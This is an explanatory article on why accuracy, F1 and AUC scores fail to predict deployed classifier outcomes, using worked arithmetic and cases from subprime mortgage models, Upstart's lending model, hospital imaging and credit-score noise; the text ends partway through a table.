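# Why accuracy, F1 and AUC do not predict how deployed models turn out: cases from credit, hospital imaging and elsewhere

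## What accuracy, F1 and AUC measure, and what they leave out

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups. It might estimate whether a loan applicant will default, or whether a brain scan shows a bleed. Most binary classifiers are now built with machine learning, in which a computer fits the program to thousands of past cases with recorded answers.

Before anyone relies on a classifier, its developers normally run it on past cases kept out of the fitting, compare its answers with the recorded ones, and reduce the comparison to a single number called a test-set score, often accuracy, F1 or AUC. Lenders, hospitals and regulators may then treat this score as a forecast of the deployed outcome, meaning what happens to people, money or workload once somebody acts on the classifier's output. Bad deployed outcomes, or operational harms, include a missed bleed and a ward with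 so many false alarms that nurses stop looking at them.

A correctly computed accuracy, F1 or AUC score can still fail to predict how a model performs once deployed. Some of the reasons are specific to certain models and places, while others are arithmetic and apply to any classifier.

### Four counts and the scores built from them

Call something a true case if the condition is really there (the borrower does default, the bleed is real) and a non-case otherwise. Testing a classifier then yields four counts. True positives (TP) are true cases that the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are true cases that it misses. False positives (FP), or false alarms, are non-cases that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are non-cases that it leaves alone. Statisticians call the two-by-two table of these counts a confusion matrix. The common scores are fractions made from it:

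- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true cases that the model flags, which machine-learning papers usually call recall
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right, which doctors call positive predictive value
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all answers that are right
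- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.9, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. A model that flags nearly everyone when true cases are rare therefore has a low F1.

Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a doctor seeing a flagged patient does not yet know the outcome, so precision is closer to what the doctor needs.

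It also depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose somebody uses a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 people in a clinic where the prevalence (the share of true cases) is 20%, and then on 1,000 people from the general population, where it is 2%.

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| Hits (TP) | 180 | 18 |
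| Misses (FN) | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms (FP) | 80 | 98 |
| Correctly left alone (TN) | 720 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 69% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

In the clinic, more than two flags in three are right. In the general population it is fewer than one in six. Accuracy is the same to the last decimal, and the reason is visible once the formula is rewritten:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

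Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of people with and without the condition. If the two are equal, prevalence doesn't affect accuracy, but if specificity is higher, accuracy rises as the condition gets rarer. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) held sensitivity at 0.8 and specificity at 0.9 and lowered the prevalence from one in two to one in a thousand. Accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900, while precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008, so more than 99 flags in 100 were false alarms.

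When true cases are rare, a rule can be highly accurate without finding any of them. In a population with 2% true cases, a rule that flags nobody is 98% accurate. Baygin and colleagues compared such a rule with a screening model on 10,000 constructed cases, 100 of them true. The model found 80 of the 100 and raised 495 false alarms, which gave it an accuracy of 0.949, compared with 0.990 for the rule that flagged nobody.

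F1 does reflect the change in the table above, which is why many people prefer it when true cases are rare. But its formula leaves out true negatives (TN). With 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, F1 is 0.900 whether the model also correctly cleared 10,000 healthy people or none, as Baygin and colleagues show. F1 also depends on which group is labelled the true cases. In one of their tables, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.727 when the rarer group has that label and 0.984 when the other group does. F1 also changes with prevalence, so a lower F1 at a second hospital may show only that a smaller share of people there are ill. Of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed for medical use, only F1 failed both of their requirements: that correct probabilities should earn the best expected score, and that a measure should either assess purely statistical performance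 or properly weigh the consequences of errors.

### The ROC curve and AUC

Most classifiers output a score, often a probability, and somebody picks a threshold above which the score triggers an action. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with a point for every possible threshold. The point's height is the sensitivity, and its horizontal position is the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity. Random guessing produces the diagonal, while a perfect model's curve goes straight up the left edge and along the top.

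AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with a tie counting as half.

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (true cases × non-cases)

The worked example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one true case and one non-case in the clinic, and 20 × 980 = 19,600 in the general population. If the model only answers yes or no, it ranks a pair correctly when it flags the true case and not the non-case, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. In another 18% of pairs, both get the same answer, and these ties count as half. AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 in both places. Because AUC is an average over these pairs, it doesn't depend on how many true cases and non-cases there are.

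This makes AUC convenient for comparing models between places with different prevalence, but it also means that AUC does not reflect the 98 false alarms for 18 hits. PR AUC does. It is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity over all thresholds, and it falls as true cases become rarer. For a model that guesses, PR AUC is roughly equal to the prevalence, so a value of 0.5 is poor where cases are common and impressive where they are rare. When Baygin and colleagues took a balanced set of scores and copied each non-case 99 times, AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, the usual estimate of PR AUC, dropped from 0.884 to 0.354. Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, give the example of a model with an AUC of 0.95 and a PR AUC of 0.58 at a prevalence of 5%. People disagree about whether this is a defect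 of AUC or only of how it is used.

Credit-card debt provides an instance with real data. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, fitted a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, to the records of 30,000 card holders, some of whom had defaulted. They split the records into five parts, fitted the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. Average accuracy was 0.815 and AUC 0.757. PR AUC was 0.523, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, was 0.385. MCC is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and the true labels, and it takes in all four counts:

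MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. In the worked example above, it falls from 0.73 to 0.35 as prevalence drops.

Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstated how well the model picks out defaulters. The results support this, though the size of the overstatement depends on the share of customers who default. If one in five did, approving everyone would already be 80% accurate, and the model's 0.815 would be hardly any gain. Its PR AUC of 0.523 would still be far better than the 0.20 expected from guessing, so the model does have some ability to identify defaulters. But in about one in four pairs of a defaulter and a customer who paid, it rated the customer who paid as riskier, which is hard to tell from an accuracy above 80%. The experiment used only stored records and nobody was refused a card, so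 none of the four numbers measures an outcome of deployment.

### The missing threshold

AUC averages over every threshold, but a user has to choose one. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, measured how much this matters for eleven classifiers that predict whether a machine-written text is faithful to its source. Opitz computed each classifier's AUC on nine data sets. To simulate real use, he then took each data set in turn, fitted the threshold on the other eight and measured accuracy on that one. The average AUC was 0.739 and the average accuracy was 0.640. The classifier with the best average AUC came second on accuracy, and the one with the third-best average AUC came first.

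AUC and accuracy are on different scales, so the drop of ten points should not carry too much weight. The individual cases are more informative, and they show that either measure can mislead. On one data set, a system called FactCC had an AUC of 0.759 but an accuracy of 0.184, far worse than chance. It could rank the texts fairly well, but the imported threshold seems to have given nearly all of them the rarer label. On another data set, BLEU, a crude measure of word overlap, was last of the eleven by AUC, at 0.493, but second by accuracy, at 0.898. Its high accuracy is misleading, since three other systems had exactly the same accuracy, which is what would happen if all four gave every text the more common label.

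When Opitz instead fitted the threshold on part of the same data set, average accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the fitting method, and the systems ranked in roughly the same order as they did by AUC. AUC is therefore a fair guide for someone who has labelled cases from the place where the model will run, but an optimistic one for someone who has to borrow a threshold from elsewhere.

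### Calibration

The probability itself often matters, such as when a lender sets an interest rate or a surgeon weighs an operation. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the people it assigns a 20% risk turn out to be true cases. The usual check is to group people by predicted risk and plot the observed share of true cases in each group against the prediction.

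AUC does not detect this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%, and five borrowers have predicted risks of 4%, 9%, 16%, 36% and 64%. The lender refuses two of them. If the software then replaces each probability with its square root, the risks become 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the lender refuses four. AUC stays the same because the borrowers are still in the same order.

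Van Calster and colleagues give a hypothetical example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, its AUC would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The actual model also underestimated risk, though less severely, when it was tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its AUC was 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its probabilities.

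To correct this, they refitted the probabilities to agree better with the observed frequencies. At the recommended threshold of 10%, sensitivity improved, specificity and precision fell, and accuracy and F1 got markedly worse. That threshold is based on the judgement that operating on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. Neither accuracy nor F1 includes this weighting. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would have kept the original, whose probabilities agreed less well with the observed frequencies.

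Accuracy and AUC can stay the same when a model's probabilities get worse. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of one set of predictions, one well calibrated, one underconfident and one overconfident. All three had an AUC of 0.825 and, at a threshold of 0.5, an accuracy of 0.769. Accuracy can also favour the model with worse probabilities, as Liu and colleagues found with two real models that rated cars. A single decision tree had higher accuracy than a random forest, 0.917 to 0.904, but its log loss was 3.00 and the forest's was 0.34. Log loss is a penalty that grows steeply with confidence in a wrong answer, so lower is better. Weighing the expected costs of a decision requires good probabilities, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, and AUC does not check for them.

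### Averages and the people inside them

Each of these scores summarizes performance across everyone in the test, so it can be high even when the model does badly on one group. Suppose a detector catches 95% of true cases in one group and 45% in another, and the first group supplies nine tenths of all true cases. Overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which does not show that the detector misses more than half of the true cases in the second group. If the detector moves to a clinic where each group supplies half of the true cases, overall sensitivity falls to 70%, even though sensitivity within each group is unchanged.

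In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found real examples by sorting test images into finer groups than the labels provided. A hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, where doctors would presumably most want help. The worst case was a detector of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, which had an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

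A chest drain is a shortcut for predicting the label in stored images, but it is a sign that someone has already found and treated the collapsed lung, not a sign of the disease itself. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score came mostly from patients who no longer needed an alert. The model was meant to flag patients without a drain, and its score for them was 0.77.

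Oakden-Rayner and colleagues needed a specialist to relabel images by hand, but a computer can also search for subgroups on which a model performs poorly. Such searches can find wider gaps than the usual breakdown by recorded characteristics. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports one in which sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 between subgroups. Any search for extremes will find some by chance, but the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant in 7 of 15 subgroups.

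### When the data in use differ from the data in the test

So far we have mostly considered models used on the same population they were tested on. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution p(x, y) from which the test set was sampled and the distribution of the data in use, where x stands for the inputs (the image, the income, the blood pressure) and y for the outcome. Like much of the literature, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*.

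In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but people with the same inputs still face the same risk, p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model built on posts from one social-media platform and used on another. The model's predicted probabilities can stay accurate, but sensitivity and AUC may still change because the new population may contain a larger share of hard cases.

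Prior probability shift is a change in prevalence, p(y), when the distribution of features within each class, p(x | y), does not change, as in the worked example. Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold stay the same, as does AUC, but precision, F1 and calibration change. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct the predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem if the new prevalence is known. The calculation is easiest in odds. A flag from the model above multiplies a person's odds of being a true case by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At 20% prevalence, it raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. At 2%, it raises them from 1:49 to 9:49, or 16%.

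Concept shift, the hardest kind to correct, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x). People with the same recorded inputs now fare differently than before. No general formula corrects for this, because the old data do not contain the new relation. For lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common cause.

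In practice the forms occur together, and the cause can be mundane. Fernández-Narro and colleagues used the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 (the database disguises dates, so the years may be off by one in either direction). They fitted models separately for each year to predict death in hospital, and tested each model on every year. The results fell into two blocks, before and after the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. The switch coincided with a loss of performance, even though the researchers had already merged both sets of codes into common chapters. The change in codes was apparently enough to disturb the models, whether or not the diseases themselves had changed.

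### The links between a score and an outcome

There are at least five steps between a model's test-set score and its outcome in deployment, and an excellent model can fail at any of them.

1. Population. The people in use have to resemble the people in the test, in their mix of subgroups as well as in prevalence. Even "new cases" can mean two things. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 snippets of brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If snippets from one person land in both the fitting data and the test data, the score describes how the model does on people it has already met. For a claim about strangers, the sample size is 30.

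2. Label. The recorded answer may not be the thing that the decision maker wants to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, retells the story of a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, with an AUC of 0.86. A second program, fitted to the same records, came up with the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. In those records it did, probably because doctors sent asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, where the treatment saved them. The deaths were correctly counted. But the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger without special care, and a hospital that followed the model would have put asthmatics at the back of the queue.

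3. Threshold. Somebody has to choose one, and the choice can matter as much as the model. From one and the same set of scores, Baygin and colleagues obtained sensitivities between 78% and 95% with five common rules for setting the threshold, and the rule that maximised F1 was the one that caught only 78%.

4. Human response. A flag does nothing until a person acts on it. If a model catches 90% of true cases and staff follow up 60% of its flags, true and false alike, help reaches 54%. The follow-up rate may itself depend on precision, since people who find that five alarms in six are false have some reason to ignore the sixth.

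5. Effect of the action. The response has to do some good: a correct warning about a patient whom no available treatment can help leaves the patient no better off. Where the treatment does work, it changes the very outcome that the model predicted, and a patient whom a timely alarm saved goes into the records as a false alarm. Bringing in an algorithm can also change how a hospital works, and with it the data that the algorithm goes on to receive, as *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns, so a score from before the introduction may no longer describe the model a year later.

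## Credit, first case: default models when lending conditions change

Banks use default models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The models are built from the records of earlier loans, so they work only if new borrowers behave like past borrowers with the same records. In the United States this assumption failed for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people who had recently had credit trouble. Models in wide use severely underestimated how many of these borrowers would default, and an index tied to the top-rated securities backed by such loans fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007.

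Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to mortgages from 1997 to 2000 and compared its predictions with what happened to mortgages from 2001 to 2006. They built the model themselves and no lender used it, so its errors show what would have happened to a lender who relied on it.

The main change between the two periods was the growth of securitization, in which lenders bundle loans and sell the right to the repayments to investors, who then bear the losses. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

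### The model and its errors

The data came from a vendor that estimated its records covered more than 90% of securitized subprime loans. Rajan and colleagues kept only loans used to buy a home the borrower would live in, about 2.9 million over the ten years. Each record included the borrower's FICO score, which summarizes credit history. FICO scores nearly always lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. Each record also included the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's price), the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets.

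The model was a logistic regression, long the standard tool in consumer credit. It adds up the recorded facts with a weight for each and turns the sum into a probability of default within 24 months:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁ × FICO + β₂ × interest rate + β₃ × loan-to-value + …

The weights came from 267,511 loans, with a separate set of weights for borrowers who had provided little or no documentation. For fully documented loans, β₁ was −0.009 and β₂ was 0.231. A score 100 points higher therefore multiplied the odds of default by e^(−0.9), or 0.41, and an extra percentage point of interest multiplied them by 1.26.

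This kind of model worked within the early period. When Rajan and colleagues fitted it to loans with little documentation from 1997 and 1998, it underestimated the 11.0% default rate on similar loans from 1999 by only 0.9 percentage points. For loans from 2000, the actual rate was 11.9% and the error was 1.0 point. Neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a lender who ran this check would have found no problem with the model.

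The model fitted to 1997–2000 predicted too few defaults on the later loans in every year. The predictions in the table are the actual default rates minus the average errors.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
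| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 |

From 2001 to 2004 the model predicted fewer and fewer defaults. Borrowers looked safer because their average FICO score rose from 611 to 639. One in three of the loans made in 2006 defaulted, while the model had predicted one in thirteen. These figures understate the gap, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of the loans had run for 24 months.

These are calibration errors, which AUC does not detect. Rajan and colleagues did not report AUC, but another of their tests suggests that the ranking got worse too. They used the model's predictions as the only input to a new logistic regression, which can rescale them to correct for predicted default rates that are generally too low. They then measured how much better this regression explained who defaulted than the average default rate alone, on a scale where 100% is perfect. The original model had scored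 about 7% on the loans it was fitted to. The rescaled predictions scored about 3% for loans from 2001 and 1% for loans from 2006.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. Among loans from 2006, the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the FICO score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher. In a version of the test that refitted the model every year, the errors for loans with little documentation and loans with full documentation were about equal in 2001 and 2002. By 2006, the error was 20.1 points for loans with little documentation and 9.8 points for loans with full documentation.

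### How the same score came to mean a riskier borrower

Rajan and colleagues attribute the pattern to what lenders knew about borrowers beyond the recorded data. They use "hard information" to mean facts an outsider can verify, such as a FICO score or a tax return. Soft information takes staff time to collect, because a loan officer learns it by talking to the applicant or looking closely at the file. The officer might learn that a job may not last, that a borrower has income without papers to prove it, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

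A lender that keeps its loans bears the loss when borrowers default, so it has a reason to pay for that time, at least for applicants whose hard information leaves room for doubt. It turns some of these applicants away despite their acceptable scores. The remaining borrowers are safer than their scores alone would suggest, and in a model fitted to their loans, this extra safety appears as an effect of the scores.

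Selling a loan removes the lender's reason to screen the borrower. Investors see only the hard information and the interest rate, so they pay the same for two loans that match on these, whatever else the loan officer has learned. Interviews would cost the lender money without getting it a better price. In the economists' formal model, a lender that sells a small enough share of its loans keeps collecting soft information, and one that sells a large enough share stops. Investors in the model know that screening has stopped and pay less for the loans, but the lower price does not lead lenders to resume screening, because a lender that did screen could not prove it.

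Suppose 100 people with the same score and loan-to-value ratio apply for a mortgage. Seventy have an 8% risk of default and thirty have a 40% risk, and only an interview can tell the two groups apart. A lender that interviews everyone and turns away 25 of the riskier group makes 75 loans and can expect 7.6 defaults, a rate of 10%. A lender that skips the interviews makes 100 loans and can expect 17.6 defaults, or 18%. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict 10% for the second lender's too. The default rate among borrowers with the same score and ratio has changed, which is concept shift, even though the applicants are the same.

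The interest rates in the data fit this account. When lenders use soft information, borrowers with the same score get different rates. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. If lenders had knowingly used cheaper funding to take on riskier customers, one would expect the spread to widen, because they would have charged those customers more.

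### Was securitization the cause?

Falling house prices account for a large part of the final collapse in accuracy, but not for the errors that came before it. Rajan and colleagues refitted their model every year and gave it the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years *after* each loan, information no forecaster could have had when the loan was made. The average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for loans from 2005, and from 15.1 to 6.1 for loans from 2006. The adjustment made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising.

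A more serious objection comes from later mortgages. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied loans from 2004 to 2016, including safer loans and loans that lenders had kept. The private securitization market behind the subprime boom had collapsed around 2008, yet both logistic regression and machine learning models of default still quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years. Kiefer and Mayock therefore call the securitization explanation "unsatisfying". They argue that the relationship between what a lender records at the start and what later happens to the borrower's finances and house price changes with the economy. Fitting the models to loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for a random forest.

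The two findings are compatible. Kiefer and Mayock's results show that default models can fail without a boom in securitization, so the boom cannot be the general cause. But a changing economy does not easily explain why the errors of 2003 to 2006 were so much larger for borrowers with little documentation. Most of these borrowers lived in the same areas as the fully documented ones and faced the same local house prices. They may have been more vulnerable to a downturn, but the difference in errors appeared before prices fell.

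It is less certain how far the result applies to the industry's models. Rajan and colleagues describe their model as "similar in philosophy" to LEVELS, Standard & Poor's model, and the main rating agencies all relied on hard information such as credit scores and the location of the house. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% and made its model depend less on the FICO score, which is roughly the correction the research would suggest. The economists did not test LEVELS itself, so the error sizes above apply only to their own model.

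The economists did find indirect evidence that the rating agencies had missed the same risk. Top-rated mortgage securities are protected by lower-rated ones that absorb the first losses. If the agencies had seen the danger, this cushion should have been thicker for the pools of loans on which the economists' model was most wrong. In fact, the thickness of the cushion had hardly any relation to the size of the model's errors.

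### Upstart: a model in use

Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning model approves and prices consumer loans, which are funded mostly by banks, credit unions and investors. Many accounts of failed credit models don't name the lender, and some are invented exercises, but Upstart is publicly listed and has to report its results.

Upstart's business suffered when pandemic stimulus payments ended and interest rates rose, and shareholders sued. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, one 2022 complaint alleged that the model could not adequately account for economic conditions such as interest rates, and that Upstart was turning fewer applicants into borrowers as a result. The plaintiffs withdrew that complaint, but a related case in Ohio continued. Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reports that in September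 2023 a judge let investors proceed with some claims that Upstart had made misleading statements about its model. The ruling decided only whether the claims could go forward, and did not establish how losses on the loans of 2021 and 2022 compared with the model's predictions. The allegation about interest rates also concerned both the risk of default and the price at which investors would buy loans.

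In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a corrected quarterly report, Upstart itself forecast that later personal loans from five quarters would earn less than the returns it targeted when it made them. These were the four quarters from spring 2023 to early 2024 and the last quarter of 2024. The figures exclude very small loans.

Loans can return less than their target even when defaults are no higher than predicted, because early repayment also reduces the interest they earn. Investors may still make money on such loans. Upstart reported in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that each of eight recent quarterly groups of loans was returning at least 6.2 percentage points more than US government bonds. Three of the quarters later forecast to miss their targets seem to be among those eight. The evidence therefore shows that the model's loans sometimes earned less than planned, which is a much milder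 failure than that of the subprime forecasts.

In the summer of 2025 the model apparently erred in the other direction. According to executives in Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company's index of economic risk rose modestly in July and August, and the model approved fewer applicants and raised interest rates. The conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, although applications had risen by more than 30%. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* reports that lending totaled about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected.

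Upstart said in its results statement that the platform was "performing exactly as designed", but on the call the same day its chief executive, Dave Girouard, said that the model was "maybe overreacting", and added that this was better than reacting too little. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the model's caution partly to real volatility in the economy and partly to the model's design and chance variation in its samples. He expected changes to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings. Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that an investor sued in April 2026, alleging that the model, Model 22, was calibrated too conservatively. The allegation resembles Girouard's comment on the call.

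The episode depended on the level of predicted risk. Upstart treats "separating and calibrating risk" as two tasks, and Gu's explanation was about calibration. If a model raises everyone's predicted risk because the economy looks worse, its AUC can stay the same while more applicants miss the approval threshold or get offers too expensive to accept.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Nobody knows whether the applicants who were refused or priced out because of the model would have repaid, so nobody can tell whether it overreacted. A lender that refuses everyone its model flags can observe only two of the four counts in a confusion matrix, the unflagged borrowers who default (false negatives) and those who repay (true negatives). It can't tell true positives from false positives, because it never lent to either group.

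Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses them, and 56 of the other 700 default. The lender knows that 8% of its borrowers defaulted, but its records don't show how many of the 300 would have. If 90 of them would have defaulted, the model has a precision of 30% and a sensitivity of 62%, and the lender refused 210 people who would have repaid. If 210 of them would have defaulted, precision is 70%, sensitivity is 79%, and the lender refused 90 people who would have repaid.

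The same gap affects tests before a model goes into use, because the stored loans are those that an earlier lender or model approved. A new model may be meant to approve people whom the earlier one refused, but the test set has no loans to those people. The subprime data also had no loans to applicants who failed the interview, so it couldn't show how much the interviews had reduced defaults.

A partial remedy is to find out whether refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere. At the end of 2025 Upstart released Model 25, which matches past applicants with similar loans they took from other lenders. The company says accuracy improved more than 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on others, but this ratio does not show whether the first gain was large or the second was tiny. The method still misses applicants whom every lender refused. It also relies on loans with different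 terms, and a higher interest rate can itself make a borrower more likely to default, so a lending decision can change the outcome the model is meant to predict.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Even for approved borrowers, a lender has to wait to learn the outcome. If default means being 90 days behind within the first year, the lender can't label a loan as good until a year after making it. A model fitted today on the newest complete data is therefore a year out of date.

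Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, built this delay into their tests. They used three sets of past loans: personal loans from the American platform LendingClub, small-business loans from the US Small Business Administration (SBA), and motorcycle and scooter loans from a lender in India. They fitted several kinds of model to the earliest loans, then tested them on other loans from the same period (an in-time test) and on somewhat later ones (an out-of-time test). After a gap to allow for loan outcomes to become known, they ran the best model on still later loans, a stage they call production. Even this stage used old records, so it did not affect who received a loan.

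| Loans and best model | AUC, in-time | AUC, out-of-time | AUC, twelfth production period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, XGBoost | 0.705 | 0.687 | 0.679 |
| SBA, XGBoost | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| Indian two-wheelers, random forest | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.599 |

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each production period is a quarter for the SBA loans and a month for the others.

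The out-of-time test was a good guide to later performance for the LendingClub loans, but it was falsely reassuring for the SBA loans because AUC rose before it fell. The two-wheeler model's AUC fell the most and ended not far above 0.5, the level of random guessing. Some of the percentages that Amed and colleagues give for the two-wheeler loans do not match their own tables, so that final AUC is best treated as approximate.

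The LendingClub model's F1 fell by more than a third, from 0.403 in the in-time test to 0.256 in the twelfth production month, while its AUC fell by less than 4%. Much of the difference is probably due to the share of loans that went bad, which was 18.6% in the test set but only 11.8% in the production set. A model with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.64 would have an F1 of 0.40 at the first rate and 0.30 at the second, even though it would be just as good at telling borrowers apart.

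Amed and colleagues propose to keep refitting the model and to replace it whenever a newer version does better on recent loans. By the twelfth production period, this had raised AUC from 0.679 to 0.701 for LendingClub and from 0.889 to 0.948 for the SBA loans. A lender gains less from refitting when conditions change quickly and outcomes arrive slowly, as happened with subprime mortgages. When Rajan and colleagues refitted their model with loans up to 2005, the average error for 2006 fell from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. But a lender in January 2006 could not have done as well, because the newest loans with a complete 24-month record were then those from the end of 2003, before the worst of the deterioration.

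## Credit, second case: scores that are less accurate for some borrowers

The subprime models failed because lending changed after their data was collected. Even when conditions stay the same, a credit score can be less accurate for some borrowers than for others. A single AUC for all applicants does not show this difference because it is an average. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference among American mortgage applicants and estimated how much it affects who gets a loan.

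They use "noise" to mean random error in how a score measures a person's true risk of default. A noisy score can be right on average, but it is less reliable for any one person.

### How much less accurate the scores are

TransUnion, a credit bureau that keeps records of Americans' debts and repayments, supplied anonymized files on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017. The files included VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, but not race, so Blattner and Nelson estimated minority status from names and addresses. They counted applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

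To test the score on refused applicants as well, they looked at how people repaid their other debts. An applicant counted as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. This let them include about 27 million refused applications alongside 20 million approved ones.

The substitute is rough. It identified only 35% of the approved applicants who fell seriously behind on the mortgage itself. It matched the mortgage record in 94% of cases, but assuming that nobody falls behind would have matched it just as often.

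Measured this way, the score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The score therefore ranked a defaulter and a non-defaulter in the wrong order about 20% of the time when both were minority applicants, compared with 14% when both were non-minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones. These results come from real scores and repayments. A separate estimate using mortgage defaults gave gaps of similar size, which makes the rough substitute less worrying.

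### Thin files or a poor model?

A score might be noisier for a minority group because the model suits the majority better. American law forbids lenders to use race in a credit model, so they have to use one formula for everyone, and most of the data used to fit it comes from the majority. If this were the cause, better modelling could fix it.

Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models to predict default from the credit files of 364,979 applicants. They fitted a separate model to each group, and also a shared model that gave both groups equal weight. The table shows the AUC for each version.

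| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
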